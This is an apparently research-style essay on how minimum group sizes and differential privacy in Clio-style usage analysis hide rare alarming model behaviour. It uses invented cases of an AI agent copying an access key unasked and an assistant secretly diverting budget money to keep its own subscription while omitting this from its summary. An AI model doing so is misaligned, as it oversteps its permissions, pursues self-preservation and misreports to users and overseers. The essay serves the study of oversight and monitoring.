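# Minimum group sizes in private AI usage analysis and the detection of rare alarming model behavior

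## How private usage analysis works and why rare episodes are a problem for it

Private usage analysis is the study of how people use an AI assistant without anyone reading their conversations. A company that runs an assistant holds millions of transcripts, which are good evidence of what people ask for and how the model responds, but are also full of medical worries, legal trouble and business plans. The best documented tool for this kind of analysis is Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", which the AI company Anthropic built for its assistant Claude. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. AI models summarize a sample of conversations and sort the summaries into groups, and people see only descriptions and counts of the groups. This arrangement is called aggregated analysis here. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights,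 according to a notice dated 24 August 2026 at the top of *Clio* (Anthropic, 2024), the blog post that introduced it.

Anthropic promises customers in its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that when it uses Clio for research, employees get no access to raw conversations and the results cover broad patterns, never one person's behavior. To support this promise, a group must contain enough different users before anyone may learn that it exists.

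Private usage analysis shows what many conversations have in common, so it works well for questions about users, who are numerous and whose habits repeat. It is less suited to questions about the model, because if a model were pursuing some aim of its own, the only sign might be one strange conversation among millions, and the analysis would leave that conversation out.

### Goal-revealing episodes

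Suppose a customer asks a coding agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools) to speed up a slow program. The agent does so, but without being told to, it also copies an access key to a place where later runs could retrieve it. This would be a goal-revealing episode, meaning a conversation or agent run in which the model's conduct is evidence of an aim nobody gave it.

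One such case can matter a good deal, because a single sound counterexample disproves the claim that a model never does a certain thing, no matter how many conversations are uneventful. A user who asks for something terrible reveals something about one person, but the model that copied the key is the same trained system that serves everyone else. Whatever produced the behavior is therefore presumably present in all the other conversations too, and could produce it again under the right circumstances. Those circumstances may be rare today only because few customers give an agent access keys and leave it alone. A low count would then reflect how seldom the opportunity arose, and would be little evidence of how the model behaves when it does.

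A single case can also mislead, and often will. The most obvious reason is role-play. Tamkin and colleagues found a cluster on Claude's consumer service for users who had the model act as Dungeon Master, the narrator and referee of a fantasy game, and another for "unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes". In that setting, a villain's speech about deceiving his creators is what the user asked for. Leading prompts can mislead too. A user who tells a model that it faces deletion tonight and asks what it would do to survive has supplied most of the answer. People do probe models in this way, and Tamkin and colleagues noticed a larger share of prompts that tested the limits of AI systems in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, than on Claude's own service. Alarming behavior can also be a plain error, as when an agent deletes the wrong folder because it mistook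 one file path for another.

To tell these apart, an investigator needs the instructions the model received, everything that came before the odd act, and the output of any tools the model was using. Ideally, the investigator would also run the same situation again. Aggregated analysis supplies none of this. It can also add false alarms, because the model that describes the conversations misjudges some of them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a technical supplement to a pilot with outside researchers, warns that Claude will produce a criticism if asked to criticize a conversation in which nothing went wrong. For example, it may label a correct answer without hedging "overconfidence". The appendix advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option in every such question. An alarming cluster name is therefore weak evidence that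 the model behaved alarmingly, and nobody can check it without the transcripts.

### From conversations to clusters

A Clio run starts with a sample of conversations. For their general survey of usage, Tamkin and colleagues sampled one million conversations from the week of 17 to 24 October 2024, when users were sending Claude millions of messages a day. They had two sampling methods. One picks conversations at random, so short and long ones are equally likely to be chosen. The other picks single replies by the model at random and takes the conversation up to that reply, which favors long conversations because they contain more replies. The choice of method matters somewhat for finding strange behavior by agents, whose runs tend to be long. With either method, an episode outside the sample is lost before any privacy rule applies.

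Analysts can narrow the sample with a yes-or-no screening question that a model answers for every conversation. Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic's staff screened for conversations about politics and voting. Researchers screened for conversations that could involve an occupational task for *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the first paper in the Anthropic Economic Index series on AI use at work.

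The system then extracts facets. A facet is a question answered about every conversation, such as its language, its topic, its number of turns, or how worrying it looks on a scale of 1 to 5. A simple program can count turns. For most other facets, a small Claude model reads the transcript and writes an answer of at most two sentences. The subject of the question determines which details are kept. The standard "request" facet covers the user's overall request, and the software begins the model's answer with the words "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". In the hypothetical case of the copied key, the natural completion is "speed up a slow program". Under the general instructions, the model should also avoid mentioning Claude or the chatbot, although one of the sample answers records that the AI system refused a request.

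Researchers can write facets about the model's conduct instead. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gives the example "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?" The design would also allow a facet on whether the assistant did something outside its instructions. But someone has to think of the question first, and the accuracy figures in the Clio paper come from facets about topics, so they don't show how accurate judgments about behavior are.

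The third step turns each written answer into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in Clio) that places texts with similar meanings close together. An old and simple algorithm called k-means then sorts these points into clusters. The analyst fixes the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm looks for k centers c₁ … c_k such that the total

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²

is as small as possible, where xᵢ is the point for conversation i and the inner term is its squared distance to the nearest center. Each conversation then belongs to its nearest center. The method has no category for things that fit nowhere. A conversation unlike any other still joins some cluster, usually the one whose subject it happens to share, and Tamkin and colleagues list poor grouping of "rare, outlier topics" among the tool's weaknesses. They found that k-means worked surprisingly well all the same, since the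 kinds of conversation people have shade into one another rather than forming separate islands.

Clio uses many thousands of clusters for a large dataset. Tamkin and colleagues do not publish the exact numbers, saying that someone running a coordinated campaign could use them to work out how much traffic they could send without it showing up as a separate cluster. Their estimate of running costs assumes an average of 100 conversations per cluster. At that size, the conversation with the copied key would be grouped with about 99 requests to make programs faster.

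A larger Claude model then names and describes each cluster. It receives 50 randomly chosen summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so that the description captures what distinguishes the group. The name can be up to ten words long and should reflect "most of the statements (rather than reflecting only one or two)". This instruction is sensible for mapping usage, but it also means that an unusual member should not affect the name, even if its summary is accurate and included in the random sample.

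Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so the last step builds a hierarchy. Claude proposes broader categories, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to a parent and names the parents afresh, level by level. The levels shrink by a constant ratio. With L levels, n_base clusters at the bottom and n_top at the top, each level has

(n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

times as many clusters as the level beneath it. For 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the ratio is one tenth, which gives 1,000, then 100, then 10.

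A run of Clio on WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, illustrates how much detail is lost at higher levels of clustering. One user wanted examples of things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Clio placed the conversation in a cluster on deep questions about reality and life, then in a broader one on philosophical concepts, and finally under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Another user's conversation, about reducing the load on a graphics processor while training a language model, ended up under the same top heading. Analysts browse the clusters as a tree or as a map, which they can color by other facets, such as the share of refusals.

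### Four privacy layers

Tamkin and colleagues count as private any information that could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Because Clio's output is free text, they found it hard to apply formal guarantees such as differential privacy, which ensures mathematically that an output is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data was included. Instead, they use four layers of protection and test how much private information gets through.

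As the first layer of privacy protection, the model that answers the facet questions must omit from its summaries names, places, phone numbers, email addresses and all proper nouns.

The second is the minimum cluster size, also called an aggregation threshold. Clio keeps a cluster only if it contains enough distinct accounts and enough conversations. Both conditions are necessary because one busy customer could otherwise fill a cluster alone. The reason Anthropic gives for the threshold in the blog post is that low-frequency topics "might be specific to individuals".

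In the third layer, the model that writes the cluster descriptions gets the same instruction to leave out private information. In the fourth, another model scores each cluster name and description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody) and removes those that are too specific. The audit checks for identifying details, so a description of a shocking subject can pass. In the examples given to the auditor, a description of severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5, and a request for help with the website of a named bubble-tea shop gets a 2.

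A summary of a goal-revealing episode, such as "The assistant copied an access key without being asked", names nobody and could easily pass the first, third and fourth of these layers, though removing details might leave an investigator without useful information, such as which system the key opened. The minimum cluster size, however, removes any cluster with too few accounts, whatever the cluster describes.

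### What Anthropic has published about the minimum

Anthropic has not published the minimum number of accounts it requires for a cluster. The technical appendix to the Clio paper gives prompts, model versions and settings in great detail and mentions "quantitative minimum aggregation thresholds", but omits their values. The 2026 appendix on the pilot also omits them. There, Anthropic says only that it drops clusters with fewer than a minimum number of conversations or accounts. This omission seems inconsistent with the company's statement in the same document that it treats no part of the method as secret.

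Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), which accompanies the January 2026 Economic Index release, sets a minimum of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a region within a country. These minimums determine which places have enough data to appear in the processed results. They can't be used to infer how many people must share a behavior before a cluster about it can appear.

Privacy testers from Imperial College London could not identify any user in the pilot's data, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the unpublished minimum number of users "substantially" in future studies. This would clearly benefit users' privacy but would make rare conduct harder to study. Outsiders cannot tell how much harder, because they know neither the old minimum nor the new one.

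Anthropic merges some clusters below the minimum with one another instead of removing them, so some published clusters combine distinct activities under one label. Readers can also recover some suppressed numbers by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70 percent of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 percent show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. A single case can therefore appear as a count, but only if the question had fixed answers and somebody had included the right one among them. A reader would learn that something happened once but would have no way to find out what.

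Published data can also make a hidden value look like a real one. The January 2026 files use the label "not_classified" both for conversations that the privacy filter removed and for those that the model could not classify. In its September 2025 Economic Index report, Anthropic plotted how often users delegate tasks to Claude and how often they work through them with Claude, and entered 0 percent wherever privacy rules hid a share. A note under the chart explains this, but readers who skip it will think the hidden shares are zero.

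### Traffic that the studies leave out

The 2024 paper reports only on the Free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai, the consumer service. It leaves out Team and Enterprise accounts, which organizations buy for their staff, and developers who use the API to build Claude into their own software. It also leaves out customers with zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their conversations.

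The 2026 pilot had much the same limits. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that three outside groups designed studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The samples came from individual subscribers and free users and excluded Team, Enterprise and API data. One sample, however, consisted of sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

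The Economic Index extends published usage studies to some business use. For the September 2025 report, Anthropic applied the same privacy-preserving methods to transcripts from API customers, and its *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) gives separate results for the API, chat and Cowork, another Claude product. A provider still can't sample zero-retention customers' use afterwards, because it keeps no transcripts.

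In 77 percent of the API transcripts in the September 2025 report, users mostly delegated the task to Claude, and in only 12 percent did they work through it together. On Claude.ai the split was nearly even. This difference matters here because an agent that works alone has more room to do something nobody asked for, and fewer people are likely to be watching when it does. The Economic Index uses facets to classify these transcripts for economic research. Those in the January 2026 release include the type of task, whether the task succeeded and how much autonomy the AI had, but none covers whether the model departed from its instructions.

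### The limits that Clio's developers state

Tamkin and colleagues write that their tool, Clio, "cannot conclusively prove the *absence* of certain patterns or behaviors", because errors at any stage, or people who deliberately disguise what they are doing, could let harmful behavior go unnoticed. They class this as an operational limit, which better models and prompts might reduce.

The other limitation that the Clio paper acknowledges bears more directly on goal-revealing episodes, and the paper describes it as fundamental. Clio finds patterns across many different conversations, so it is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". Better models would not change that, because the limitation follows from the tool's purpose. The paper's example is a single case of extreme misuse by a user, but the same reasoning applies to the model's own behavior.

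Clio's developers also present it as a way to find "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody had thought to test for, and it can do this if the risks are widespread. In one early success, Clio found a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and the network was detectable only because the conversations resembled each other. The evidence of a goal-revealing episode, by contrast, is in one transcript, and comparing it with thousands of others adds little.

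Anthropic runs a separate version of Clio for enforcement against misuse. This version omits the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorized staff can trace its results back to individual accounts.

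## Where a rare episode gets lost

Suppose the treasurer of a small charity, with a Pro subscription, asks an AI assistant to tidy next year's budget spreadsheet. One line pays for the assistant, and the board has decided to cut that line to zero. The assistant repairs the formulas as asked, but it also moves $240 from the travel budget to keep its own subscription going. It leaves this transfer out of its closing message, which lists every other change.

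The case is invented, and a full transcript might show that the assistant had only misread a note in a cell. Anyone studying the model's aims would still want to read that transcript. An aggregated analysis could lose the episode at five points, two of them because of the minimum cluster size.

### From one conversation to a published cluster

Most conversations never enter an analysis, regardless of the minimum group size. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic drew about 250,000 conversations for each study from a fixed window in April and May. If users held ten million conversations in that window (an invented figure), the treasurer's conversation had a 1 in 40 chance of being selected.

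When researchers sample the model's replies instead of whole conversations, the timing of the odd act also matters, because the transcript stops at the latest sampled reply. Suppose the treasurer's session runs to 40 replies and the assistant moves the money in the thirtieth. The analysis includes that act only if the sample contains at least one of the last 11 replies. An act in the final reply is no more likely to be included than a conversation one reply long.

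If the sample does cover the whole session, the summary must still leave out names, including Claude's. This matters little for most purposes, but here it hides that the company paid from the budget line also made the model that edited the sheet. Without the name, the summary might read "The assistant moved money between two budget lines without being asked", which sounds like a clumsy overstep. The minimum doesn't cause this loss either, because the rule against names applies to every summary, however large its cluster. A facet worded as "Did the assistant do anything to secure its own continued use?" could prevent the loss. The model would have to connect the company to the assistant while it still has the full transcript, and the answer "yes" identifies nobody.

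A question about the user's task gives a different result. The summary becomes "tidy a budget spreadsheet", and the conversation joins the other spreadsheet requests. Even a more revealing summary may end up there, because k-means places its centers wherever they most reduce the total squared distance. Take s identical points at a distance d from the center of N others. Giving those s points a center of their own lowers the total by

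s · N · d² / (s + N),

which is about s · d² when N is much larger than s. For a single episode at distance 1, the saving is therefore about 1. If splitting an ordinary cluster of 100 spreadsheet requests would lower each member's squared distance by 0.1, that split would save 10, and an extra center would do more good there. A lone case gets its own center only if it lies extremely far from everything else, or if the analyst allows so many clusters that the ordinary splits save very little. The minimum does not cause this absorption, though a high one gives analysts a reason to use fewer and larger clusters, which makes it worse.

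Once inside a large cluster, the case has almost no effect on anything an analyst can see. The model that names clusters reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from each, so in a cluster of 1,000 it has a 5 percent chance of reading the treasurer's. Coloring the map by how worrying each cluster's conversations look on average would not help much. If one conversation in a cluster of 100 scores 5 and the rest score 1, the average is 1.04. Tamkin and colleagues left clusters below 1.75 out of a published chart of such averages to keep it legible. A cluster of 100 would need 19 conversations with the top score to appear there if the rest scored 1.

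A single shocking summary might still affect a cluster's label. Anthropic warns in its 2026 appendix that cluster names tend to emphasize the most concerning conversations, so a label can sound worse than the typical conversation in the cluster. This tendency would probably not help reveal the treasurer's case, because a sentence about moving money between budget lines isn't shocking.

The published accuracy tests don't show whether a rare episode would get lost, because they involve common subjects. Tamkin and colleagues had Clio sort 19,476 synthetic conversations into 20 known categories, and it got 94 percent of them right. The categories averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, so the result is weak evidence of how Clio would handle a category with three. When people checked real clusters by hand, they judged that about 3 percent of the conversations in each did not clearly belong.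 A poor fit is therefore not unusual, and an analyst who saw one would have no particular reason to look into it.

The minimum applies only after a separate cluster has formed. Suppose the researchers did ask about self-serving acts, and the sample contained 30 cases like the treasurer's, from 28 accounts, with summaries similar enough to share a cluster. With a minimum of 50, the tool drops the cluster, and the researchers never learn that it existed. The minimum clearly causes this loss, which is the most frustrating of the five because the analysis had already found exactly what the researchers were looking for.

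Sometimes Anthropic merges undersized clusters instead of dropping them. The 30 self-serving cases might be merged with 25 in which the assistant reformatted tables and 20 in which it renamed files, again without being asked. Together these 75 conversations meet the minimum, and the cluster's name would be something like "Make unrequested changes to users' documents". That name is accurate and more useful than nothing, but the self-serving cases are only 40 percent of the group, and a reader would conclude that the assistant is too eager to tidy documents. The minimum causes this loss too, because Anthropic merges clusters to meet it. However, a mixed label doesn't prove that clusters were merged, because k-means can group small topics together even without the privacy rules.

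Removing the minimum would therefore reveal a few dozen similar cases that had already formed a cluster, but it would not help anyone find one case placed in a cluster about budget spreadsheets. Even staff using the enforcement version of Clio, which has no minimum, would need some reason to look inside that cluster.

### How common a behavior must be to appear

To isolate the effect of the minimum, assume that the facet is based on the right question, the model answers it correctly, and all the cases fall into one cluster. The actual minimum is unpublished, so the figure of 50 used here is only an illustration. It comes from *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study of privacy attacks on Clio that gives clusters of fewer than 50 chats as an example of what the tool might remove.

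Let p be the share of conversations in which the behavior occurs, and n the number of conversations in the sample. The expected number of cases is then λ = np. If cases arise independently of one another, the actual number X very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events:

P(X = k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

Adding up these probabilities for every k from 50 upward gives the chance that the cluster appears. For a sample of 250,000 conversations, the results are:

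| Frequency of the behavior | Expected cases | Chance of sampling at least one | Chance of reaching 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 | 62.5 | almost 100% | 95% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50 | almost 100% | 52% |
| 1 in 6,400 | 39 | almost 100% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | almost 100% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 92% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 22% | practically zero |

A behavior will nearly always appear in the results if it occurs once in 4,000 conversations, but almost never if it occurs once in 6,400. The minimum is most harmful at rates just below that range. At 1 in 10,000, the sample would contain about 25 cases, enough to persuade an investigator that something was going on, but they would almost never appear in the results. At 1 in a million, sampling is the bigger obstacle, because 78 percent of samples would contain no cases.

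The table suggests a simple rule. A cluster has roughly an even chance of appearing when the expected number of cases equals the minimum m, so np ≈ m, and the lowest visible rate is about

p ≈ m / n.

To be 95 percent confident that the number of cases will reach a minimum group size of m, a researcher needs an expected number of about m + 1.7√m, because the standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean. For a minimum of 50, that is 62 cases, or about 1 conversation in 4,000.

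The lowest visible rate rises in proportion to the minimum group size. With the same sample, it would be 1 in 2,500 for a minimum of 100 and 1 in 500 for a minimum of 500. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum substantially, so future studies will miss more behaviors unless their samples grow by at least the same factor.

Real cases may not arise independently. A fault might appear only after a software update, or only with one spreadsheet plug-in, so that cases come in bursts. If a behavior averages 1 in 50,000 over a year but happens entirely within about five weeks, its rate during those weeks is about 1 in 5,000. A sample from those weeks has about an even chance of revealing it, and a sample from any other time has no chance. The pilot's sample of Claude Code sessions covered periods before and after the release of a new model, so that researchers could compare usage. If half the sessions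 used the new model, anything that only the new model did would have to be twice as common in those sessions to appear as it would if the whole sample used the new model.

These calculations count conversations, but Clio also requires a minimum number of distinct accounts. When a behavior occurs at random, this second requirement makes little difference. For a report on expertise in agentic coding, Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 sessions per person. Fifty cases spread randomly across such a sample would come from nearly 50 people, unless a few heavy users supplied much of the data.

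The condition matters a great deal when a behavior depends on something unique to one customer. Perhaps an odd note in the charity's spreadsheet triggers the transfer every time the treasurer opens a new session. Two hundred cases from that one account would never qualify, no matter how large the sample. Investigators would lose an unusually good lead, because behavior that recurs under the same conditions is the easiest kind to reproduce and explain. The privacy argument is also strongest here, since a cluster made up of one account's conversations describes one customer.

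### What a larger sample can do

The visible rate is the minimum divided by the sample size, so a company can offset a higher minimum by analyzing more conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a Clio run cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, including $45 for extracting facets with a small model. At that price, analyzing 50 million conversations would cost about $24,400. With a minimum of 50, the visible rate would fall from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in a million. Even with a minimum of 500, it would be 1 in 100,000, still far below 1 in 5,000. A company that has enough stored conversations and is willing to pay can therefore raise the minimum to protect users' privacy without an equal loss in its ability to detect rare conduct.

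The estimate assumes short conversations of 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process and companies charge for. Agent runs can be much longer. At the same prices, 50 million transcripts of 50,000 tokens each would cost about $637,000. That would be a lot to spend on one study, and agent runs are the traffic in which the model has the most freedom to act.

A large sample can be collected over many runs. For its Economic Index, Anthropic now samples conversations every day. A system that sampled 137,000 a day would collect 50 million in a year. This helps only if the minimum applies to the pooled total. A behavior that occurs in 1 in a million conversations would produce about 50 cases over the year but only about one a week, so a tool that applied the minimum to each day's data separately would suppress it every time.

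The number of clusters also has to grow with the sample. At an average of 100 conversations per cluster, 250,000 conversations make 2,500 clusters and 50 million make 500,000. If an analyst kept to 2,500 clusters for the larger sample, each would hold 20,000 conversations on average, and 50 strange ones could easily go unnoticed inside one of them. Tamkin and colleagues adjust the number of clusters to the size of the dataset, but they keep the values secret, so outsiders can't judge how small a group could form its own cluster in a sample that large.

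More data won't help if the facet records only the user's task. Fifty rare episodes in 50 million conversations would be summarized as work on budgets, travel bookings and code, and scattered over clusters on those subjects. Finding them requires a facet about the model's conduct, and even that may not be enough. An assistant that favored its own survival might alter a budget in one conversation, write a slanted product comparison in another and draft an email urging renewal in a third. Anthropic notes that even variation in how Claude describes a behavior can split one topic across several clusters. If 60 cases split evenly into two clusters, each has 30, which is below the minimum of 50, and the tool drops both.

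The rule for the visible rate can take account of this. If the model recognizes a share q of the real cases, and the largest cluster collects a share c of those, the rule becomes

p ≈ m / (n · q · c).

With q at 0.8 and c at 0.5, the behavior has to be two and a half times as common before it appears.

Multiple-choice facets avoid this splitting because the tool tallies their answers without clustering them. With a yes-or-no question about self-serving acts, the budget, the comparison and the email would all count as "yes". Anthropic recommends using such questions to measure how common something is, then using open-ended clusters to find out what each category contains. The benefit depends on how accurately a model can answer the question, and accuracy is harder to achieve when true cases are rare.

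Researchers also have little opportunity to test such a question in advance. In the pilot, Anthropic had its partners try out their facets on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. But WildChat leans toward casual and creative use. A trial there could show that a question about self-serving acts produces too many false alarms, but it would be unlikely to show whether the question detects an agent altering a budget, because WildChat probably contains few or no such conversations.

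### What an empty result still rules out

Suppose researchers ask the right question of 250,000 conversations and no cluster appears. This is useful evidence about a widespread habit such as flattery, which would have shown up. But there could still have been as many as 49 cases. The usual 95 percent upper limit is then about 62 expected cases, or 1 conversation in 4,000, because at that rate a count of 49 or fewer would occur only 5 percent of the time. On a service with a million conversations a day, the result is compatible with up to 250 such episodes daily, so it is very weak evidence about an act that would be alarming even once.

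A count known to be zero would be worth much more. The chance of finding no cases in n conversations is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

Setting this probability equal to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 250,000 conversations, the limit is 1 in 83,000, about 21 times lower than the limit from the empty result. The difference is entirely due to the minimum group size, which prevents readers from telling zero cases from 49.

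If a company tried to close the gap by consistently announcing when a count was zero, the absence of an announcement would reveal that at least one case existed. The minimum is there to hide that kind of fact, even though announcing a zero doesn't itself put any customer's privacy at stake, since nobody is in the category.

Both limits assume that the model recognizes every case. If it recognizes half of them, the limits double, to about 1 in 2,000 for the empty result and 1 in 42,000 for the true zero. If nobody asked about the conduct, an empty result sets no limit.

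Readers can sometimes use subtraction to work out a count below the minimum. In the cluster of 100 conversations, for example, the published shares of 70 and 29 percent left one conversation with high frustration. Anthropic counts working out such a number as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, small group or organization.

The same arithmetic would work for a question about the model's conduct. If the tool reported that the assistant did nothing self-serving in 99 percent of a cluster of 100 budget conversations, a reader could infer that it acted in its own interest in one. If the tool hides two categories, subtraction gives only their sum. In a cluster of 10,000, one case is 0.01 percent, and a figure rounded to whole percentages would show 100. So the method works best in clusters just large enough to publish, where one conversation visibly changes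 the percentages. If a reader found a case this way, authorized staff would know which cluster to search.

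## What formal privacy guarantees imply for single events

The minimum cluster size is a rule of thumb based on someone's judgment of how many people are enough. A company could instead adopt a privacy guarantee that it can prove. This can reveal some groups of a few dozen cases that a minimum cluster size would hide. But the standard guarantee allows almost no chance of showing a single case such as the treasurer's, whatever algorithm the company uses.

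### Two definitions of privacy

The older definition, k-anonymity, applies to tables. Suppose a hospital publishes patient records without the names. Age, postcode and sex can still single out a patient when someone combines them, so such columns are known as quasi-identifiers. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k rows. If Q(i) is the combination in row i, this means

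|{ j : Q(j) = Q(i) }| ≥ k for every row i.

Under k-anonymity, each patient in a hospital's data has the same identifying details as at least k − 1 others. The hospital achieves this by making some values coarser, for example by giving a year of birth instead of a date, and deleting whatever still stands out. This hides only which row belongs to which patient. If all k patients in a group have the same diagnosis, anyone who knows that a neighbor is in the group also knows her diagnosis.

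Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a result. Take any two databases D and D′ that are identical except that one user's data is missing from one of them. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Including a user's data in the analysis can multiply the probability of any outcome she fears by at most e^ε and add at most δ. Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, call e^ε the "risk multiplier". It is 1.11 when ε is 0.1 and 2.72 when ε is 1. If the treasurer's board had a 1 percent chance of learning something embarrassing from an analysis without her data, including her data would raise that chance to at most 2.7 percent when ε is 1, ignoring δ.

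The δ term allows rare but complete failures. A procedure that published each user's whole record with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition. Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2009), in *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately*, therefore advise keeping δ below one divided by the number of users. At that value, the procedure would expose one person on average.

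### Why Clio comes with neither guarantee

Tamkin and colleagues could claim neither differential privacy nor k-anonymity because their output was free text. *Scalable Iterative Classification for Sanitizing Large-Scale Datasets* points out that making a table k-anonymous requires knowing in advance which columns could identify people. A conversation has no columns, and a question about a leaking roof might identify its author through the street, the roofer or an odd turn of phrase.

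Clio's minimum number of accounts resembles the k in k-anonymity. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a differentially private alternative, describes Clio's protection as loosely based on k-anonymity. But 50 people in a cluster hide one another only if the description fits all of them. Clio relies on its prompts and its final audit to keep out details that fit only one person.

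To guarantee differential privacy, Anthropic would have to limit how much one conversation can change the output. A conversation can shift the centers that k-means finds, and its summary may be among the 50 that the naming model reads. Nobody has a mathematical bound on how much a language model's sentence changes when one of its inputs changes. Liu and colleagues add that protection based on how well one model follows its prompts may not carry over to later models.

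A fixed minimum would violate differential privacy even if the descriptions were harmless. Suppose the minimum is 50 and somebody knows of 49 accounts in a cluster. If the cluster appears, there must be a fiftieth. The chance of showing the cluster is 0 with 49 accounts and 1 with 50, so the inequality becomes

1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ,

which holds only if δ is 1, and then the guarantee is empty. As Korolova and colleagues note, any rule that simply publishes whatever exceeds a fixed frequency fails the definition.

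### How likely a small cluster is to appear

The remedy is to make the decision partly random, so that the chance of showing a group rises gradually with its size. Researchers call this problem partition selection, and some of the earliest work on it concerned search logs. In 2006 AOL released its users' searches with numbers in place of usernames, and within days a reporter had traced one set to a 62-year-old widow. Korolova and colleagues proposed a safer method that counts how often people made each query, adds random noise to the count and publishes the query only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold.

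They describe this as "throw away tail queries", and tail queries make up most of the log. In a week of data from a major search engine, they could publish at most about 0.75 percent of the distinct queries, but these accounted for 10 to 35 percent of all searches, depending on the settings. The method is good at showing what people commonly search for, but it discards nearly every query that only a few people made.

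Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially private partition selection*, found the best possible procedure for data in which each user belongs to one group. Let p(n) be the chance of showing a cluster that n users share. A cluster with no users isn't in the data, so p(0) = 0. Adding one member changes one user's data, so the definition requires

p(n) ≤ e^ε · p(n − 1) + δ.

For a single user this gives p(1) ≤ δ. Applying it repeatedly gives

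p(n) ≤ δ · (e^(nε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

The definition must also hold for the chance of hiding the cluster, so

1 − p(n − 1) ≤ e^ε · (1 − p(n)) + δ,

and this condition becomes the stricter one once clusters are large enough. Desfontaines and colleagues prove that a procedure which always uses the highest probability that both conditions permit is itself differentially private. A real system can therefore reach these limits but never exceed them. With ε at 1 and δ at one in a million, they are:

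| Users who share the cluster | Highest permitted chance of showing it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.009% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 13 | 26% |
| 14 | 70% |
| 20 | 99.9% |
| 28 or more | 100% |

A cluster needs at least 14 users to appear more often than not, well below the illustrative minimum of 50, and by 28 users the procedure can show it every time. If each of 250,000 sampled conversations came from a different user and the facet worked perfectly, a behavior found in about 1 in 18,000 conversations would have an even chance of appearing, whereas the fixed minimum would require a rate of 1 in 5,000. A procedure with a provable guarantee could therefore, in principle, reveal rarer behaviors than the fixed minimum does.

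This comparison understates the difficulty of using differential privacy, because it covers only the decision to show a cluster. Forming and describing the clusters also uses the data, and the ε values for each step add up, as they do over repeated studies of the same users. Most people also have more than one conversation, which raises the threshold. In the search-log method, with e^ε at 10 and δ at 1 in 100,000, the threshold is 5.7 if each user contributes one query, 140 if each contributes up to 20, and 1,264 if each contributes up to 160. Someone who runs coding agents all day could easily appear in 20 clusters.

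A designer can avoid the higher threshold by protecting each conversation instead of each user, as Liu and colleagues do. But then one account with 28 similar sessions can form a visible cluster by itself, which an investigator would welcome but the customer might not.

A larger ε helps reveal small groups but not single cases. With δ still at one in a million, a cluster needs 109 users for a better-than-even chance of being revealed when ε is 0.1, but only 6 when ε is 3. For a single user, that chance is at most δ, whatever the value of ε. To give the treasurer's case an even chance, the company would have to set δ at one half, which would also permit a procedure that exposes half its users. Desfontaines and colleagues show that with δ at zero, a company can't reveal any cluster found in the data, however large.

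Later research has not removed this limit. Harrison and Manurangsi (2026), in *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy*, derive the best procedure for a variant of the definition that gives tighter bounds on total privacy loss when a company publishes many results. Under that procedure, the chance of showing a group of one is still exactly δ. They also prove that, under some privacy settings, no single procedure is best once users can belong to several groups. Methods that add noise to a count, so that they can publish a group's size as well as its existence, are slightly worse at showing groups.

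### An alarm set off by one conversation

Differential privacy means that no output may depend heavily on one person's data. If one person's conversation sets off an alarm, the chance of the alarm depends heavily on whether that person's data is present, so a differentially private analysis can't reliably raise such an alarm.

Asking a fixed question avoids the partition-selection limit, but this argument still applies. The category "the assistant acted to secure its own continued use" is defined before anyone looks at the data, so a company can publish a noisy count for it even when the true count is zero. If each user counts at most once, the usual noise for an ε of 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Readers could easily see thirty cases through that noise but couldn't tell one case from none.

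Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, prove a general version of this for δ = 0. Suppose a yes-or-no alarm should be on for one database and off for another that differs by one record. On at least one of the two, the alarm must be wrong with probability at least

1 / (1 + e^ε),
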